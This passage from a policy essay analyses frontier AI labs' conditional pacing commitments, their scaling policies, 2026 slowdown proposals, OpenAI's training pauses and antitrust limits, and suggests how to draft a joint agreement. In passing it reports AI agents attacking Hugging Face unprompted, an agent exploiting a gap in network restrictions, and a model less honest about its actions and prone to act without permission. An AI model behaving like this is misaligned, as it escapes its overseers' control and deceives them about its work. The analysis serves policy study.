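| Misses half of all cheating, with one false alarm in ten | 47% |
| Misses a fifth of all cheating, with one false alarm in ten | 26% |
| Never wrong | Any chance at all |

In the last row, A needs almost no trust, because at worst it ends up in the race it would have joined anyway. But these figures assume that A can wait for B to move. If B has made the same promise, both labs will wait, so either one has to go first or both have to move on an agreed date.

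A government rule changes the payoffs directly. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a lab gained 1 by racing, whatever its rival did, so any penalty worth more than 1 would make both labs pace. If the regulator caught only a quarter of violations, the penalty would have to be worth more than 4. Under such a rule, A would have to trust the regulator instead of B's word. A would still have to worry about B's methods, unless the rule also set standards for them.

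### What the labs' policies say about rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, came close to an unconditional promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On 24 February 2026, it dropped this commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

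Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that more powerful models had arrived before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company probably couldn't achieve some protections alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible".

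The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". One executive told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

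These reasons need different remedies. A lab with an ambiguous threshold needs a clearer one, whether or not its rivals have agreed to stop. Only the fear of stopping while rivals continue is a reason to make the promise depend on them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but preferred that it change them openly rather than quietly break them later.

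OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, set out the rules of the other two leading labs. The table gives the clauses on rivals' conduct from all three policies.

| Policy | If this happens | The lab says |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and no rival is close | It will delay until it can show that it has contained the risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
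| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | It will delay until its protections "meet or exceed" theirs |
| Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | A rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could afford | It will try hard to match it, but will not necessarily delay |
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
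| Google, 17 April 2026 | Similar models are available with few protections | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |

Anthropic's clauses date from the February rewrite. They cover cases where a lab has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful, but not the case where it doubts a close rival's precautions. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. A rival can't rely on that statement, although it may turn out to be true.

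Anthropic may already meet one of the first clause's two conditions, having a highly capable model. It counts a model as highly capable if the model could replace the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI to double the pace of progress. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The clause also requires "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find with OpenAI so close.

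OpenAI's clause has the most safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It can then loosen its own requirements only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it discloses the change publicly, and it stays more protective than the rival and shares information to prove it.

Google refers to other models in its rules for releasing models that people could misuse. Its equivalent rule for models that can automate AI research does not mention rivals' safeguards, although its security requirements for both kinds of model allow comparison with other companies. Google also warns that some protections help society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

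### How one careless release can free everyone

Suppose a fourth lab releases a model that substantially helps with cyberattacks and has almost no safeguards. OpenAI could then relax its requirements in that area. Google could decide that its own release would add little risk. Anthropic could no longer say that every competitor was careful, so its promise to match careful competitors would lapse. Each policy makes sense on its own, but a single careless release could loosen all three at once. None of the clauses requires a lab to weaken its safeguards, and Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons whatever others do.

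Suppose five labs each promise to hold back unless another continues, and each has a 10 per cent chance of continuing for its own reasons. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does, which releases the rest to continue too. On average about two labs continue, compared with 0.5 if the promises had no release clause. If it instead took two violations to release everybody, the chance of a general release would fall to 8 per cent and the average number continuing to 0.7.

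Distrust can have the same effect without any careless release. Suppose A and B each block 90 per cent of dangerous requests, but each thinks the other's safeguards work only half as well as claimed. Each has promised only to block one percentage point more than the other. A estimates that B blocks 45 per cent and lowers its own figure to 46. B then estimates that A blocks 23 per cent and drops to 24, so A drops to 13, and the two end up blocking about 2 per cent, though each has kept its promise by its own estimate. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the rival's conduct would stop this at the first step, if the check relied on more than suspicion.

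The argument about marginal risk is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, one more source may add little risk. But a model that might escape its developer's control adds a separate risk of its own. In the earlier example of two labs with independent risks, the second system raised the total risk from 20 to 36 per cent, and a rival's recklessness is a weak justification for adding those 16 percentage points.

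### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

On 28 July, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the leading companies had all adopted the word "pacing", which sounds milder than stopping. The letter showed that many staff wanted a way to slow down together, but their signatures did not bind their employers.

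In September, Amodei set out a plan in three steps. Each lab would admit outside evaluators, then labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and finally governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He wanted to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet.

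Altman and Hassabis backed the plan, as Alberto noted. Musk endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This commitment is much weaker because each lab could still race to develop those capabilities in private.

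The two governments that mattered most were hostile. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept talking anyway, working together on safety and planning their joint standards body.

In November, Amodei proposed that Congress turn the voluntary steps into law. His outline covers risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. By then the US government had made a little progress. Amodei mentions an incident hotline with China and a White House accord that recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

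Altman and Brockman made a related proposal on 30 November, which *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises. At each of a series of capability thresholds, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but has not set the threshold or said exactly how a lab would pass.

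| Step | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside labs | Working at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI |
| Shared safety standards | Three labs plan a standards body by early 2027 |
| Common checks before building stronger models | Proposed by OpenAI, with the first threshold still open |
| A joint limit on pace | Proposed by Amodei, with no binding agreement announced |
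| Cooperation between the US and China | An incident hotline, but no limit on pace |

The labs have mostly agreed on how to watch each other, but not yet on what to do with the information. The evaluators and the hotline would be useful even without a later agreement on pace, which may be why they came first.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the industry or company it is supposed to restrain. Aidan Gomez of Cohere raised this kind of objection in September when he warned against rules written by "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", the Los Angeles Times reported.

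Whether the charge is fair depends on whom a rule would bind. A limit on how fast any company may improve its models would preserve the leaders' advantage, because nobody could catch up. A limit only on models stronger than today's best would let Cohere go as fast as it liked until it reached that level. Costly paperwork could still hurt small companies under either rule. Anthropic recommends, in a footnote to its policy, sparing them unnecessary burdens, but a smaller competitor would reasonably want that protection written into law.

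### OpenAI's halts did not wait for rivals

While the labs discussed acting together, OpenAI stopped some of its work on its own. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it ran smaller experiments. The announcement set no condition about what rivals should do.

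OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own framework. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI continued some training and evaluation of Astra under stricter controls and kept many other tasks paused. Because the evidence was preliminary, it is hard to say whether the full halt should have applied. On the same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had said in the old framework that it would update it before any model reached the Critical level. Even so, a rival will put little weight on a rule that its author revises as the trigger approaches.

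OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring safeguards used about 20 per cent as much computing power as whatever they monitored. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman wanted common industry standards but said OpenAI would keep working on safety independently in the meantime.

Anthropic did not follow, telling Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. That may have been true, but it shows how little one lab's pause can do to persuade another. OpenAI paused because of its own accidents, so a rival that thought itself more careful could conclude that the problem was OpenAI's.

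OpenAI called a second halt from 20 September to 1 October, this time to the training and evaluation of its most capable models. One of its agents had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents both kinds of decision as part of pacing.

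These pauses should make a rival somewhat more confident that OpenAI would stop if it thought stopping was in its interest. They are weaker evidence that it would stay stopped, because each pause was short, OpenAI decided when to end it, and a lab that has just had an accident has practical reasons to stop and repair its systems even if it intends to race afterwards.

Thezvi suggested that Anthropic reciprocate. After releasing a small model, Haiku 5.5, it would hold back any new model in its two strongest lines until the end of the year, unless OpenAI upgraded either of its leading models or anybody caught up with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Anthropic could have made this "we stop unless you continue" promise alone. The trigger is unusually clear because everyone can see a public release, but the promise would not stop either lab from developing stronger models in private.

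### What competition law allows

US competition law makes some of these promises riskier than others. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat the most blatant kinds, such as price fixing and dividing up a market, as illegal without considering their benefits. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms to competition.

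Labs usually have a good case under the rule of reason for sharing safety findings. If A tells B how to stop a model from helping to make weapons, both can still build and sell whatever they like, and customers may get better products. The labs have to avoid exchanging sensitive commercial information, such as prices or launch plans. An agreement to limit the pace of development is different because the companies are deciding together to produce less, or later. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output, one of the classic antitrust violations.

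The labs could argue that slower competition is safer, but a court might not accept that defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the rule of reason does not allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful.

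A lab that stops alone is much safer legally, since section 1 requires an agreement. OpenAI's two pauses were unilateral, and a policy like Anthropic's, in which a company announces how it will respond to what its competitors do, probably is too. But the more two such policies depend on each other, and the more assurances the labs exchange while writing them, the more they look like an agreement. Felstead finds this problem in OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop, but it presumably needs the rival's consent to assist it.

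This helps to explain why Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for the labs while OpenAI thinks none is needed. Amodei meant forms of coordination on pace that he calls "legally challenging", while Altman meant addressing safety in general. Both can be right, because existing law lets labs admit evaluators, pause on their own and share most safety findings, but signing a joint limit on pace without official approval would be a real risk.

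#### Proposed safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a specified kind of conduct from legal action. Felstead has proposed several for AI safety, most of them based on existing arrangements.

| Proposal | What it would do | Would it cover a joint limit on pace? |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Extend its protections for joint research to safety measures that limit output | Yes, if the limit were temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger |
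| Copy the exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Let labs exchange information about AI risks freely | No |
| Restore the guidelines on collaboration that regulators withdrew in December 2024 | Say in advance that regulators will judge honest safety research by the rule of reason | Probably not |
| Ask the Justice Department for a business review | Tell the labs what the department thinks of a particular plan | Possibly, for that plan |

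The first proposal matters most for pacing. The existing act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and it limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount. But it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it currently protects joint safety research but not a joint pause. A business review would require no new legislation, though the labs would have to show regulators a plan they might prefer to keep private.

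Felstead argues that legal uncertainty deters cooperation. This is more convincing for safety research than for pacing, where the legal danger is real. A lab that doesn't want to slow down may also find it convenient to blame competition law. A rival can test this by asking the lab to take the steps that need no exemption.

### Checking a proposed agreement

Suppose A and B have drafted a one-sentence commitment: "Each lab will pace its frontier development as long as the other does the same." A suspects that B's precautions are poor and that B might cheat. Before signing, A should check what triggers the commitment, what counts as evidence, what follows a breach, how the agreement treats other labs and when it expires. The table compares three of the texts already described on these points.

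| | Anthropic's clause for a leader | OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | Thezvi's suggestion for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A highly capable model and a clear lead | A rival's release without comparable safeguards | Starts at once |
| Evidence | Anthropic's own judgement | OpenAI's rigorous confirmation, with information shared | Public releases |
| Response to a rival's progress or breach | The delay ends if the lead is no longer significant | OpenAI may loosen safeguards but must stay more protective | Anthropic may release its next model |
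| Labs outside it | Any close competitor ends the delay | Any frontier developer can trigger it | Anyone who catches up ends it |
| Expiry | No date | No date | End of the year |

The draft's trigger is too vague, because A and B could disagree for months about what "pace" means. A measure such as Anthropic's doubling of progress is more precise but hard to apply. Anthropic revised its definition in April and July 2026 and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8, which was too wide to show whether it was above or below 2. A better draft would bar each lab from starting or continuing a major training run until an outside evaluator has reviewed its written safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already says that structured safety documentation should come before any frontier reinforcement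 learning run continues. A and B could add a second trigger for accidents, so that an escape like the one at Hugging Face would stop the run at once.

The draft should name one evaluator with access to both labs to provide the evidence, and give it a deadline of perhaps 30 days. It should also say what happens if the evaluator can't decide. Since A distrusts B, A will probably want the run postponed in that case. B may accept this if the same rule applies to A, but a slow evaluator could then delay either lab for no good reason. The evaluator should report only facts it can establish, such as when a run began and whether the review was complete, not the labs' motives.

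Under the current draft, any breach would free the other lab completely, so a misunderstanding about one training run could end the agreement. A proportionate response is safer. If B started a run three weeks early, A could start its next one three weeks early too. B should have a short time, say ten days, to explain before A responds. Hiding a run from the evaluator is more serious because it destroys the evidence that the rest of the agreement depends on, so A should be free to leave if B does this.

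The draft doesn't cover other labs, although one could overtake both A and B. But if any outsider's progress released A and B from the commitment, they would have the same problem as in the five-lab example, where one violation frees everyone. They could instead agree that if another lab comes within about three months of the frontier, they may speed up just enough to stay ahead while keeping their safety reviews. This clause also addresses part of Gomez's objection, since it restrains the leaders and not the companies trying to catch up. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage over foreign rivals. That is most plausible when the lead is large, so A and B should agree in advance how large a lead they need.

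Finally, the draft needs an end date, because the right limit will change as models and safety methods improve, and because Felstead's proposed exemption for joint limits would require one. But a fixed end with no prospect of renewal would give each lab a reason to prepare a huge training run for the day after. In Skyrms' repeated game, cooperation could last only while there was at least an even chance of another round. A and B could make the agreement last six months and decide on renewal after four, with the evaluator staying in both labs for some months beyond the end. If B refused to renew, A would have two months' warning and could still see what B was preparing.
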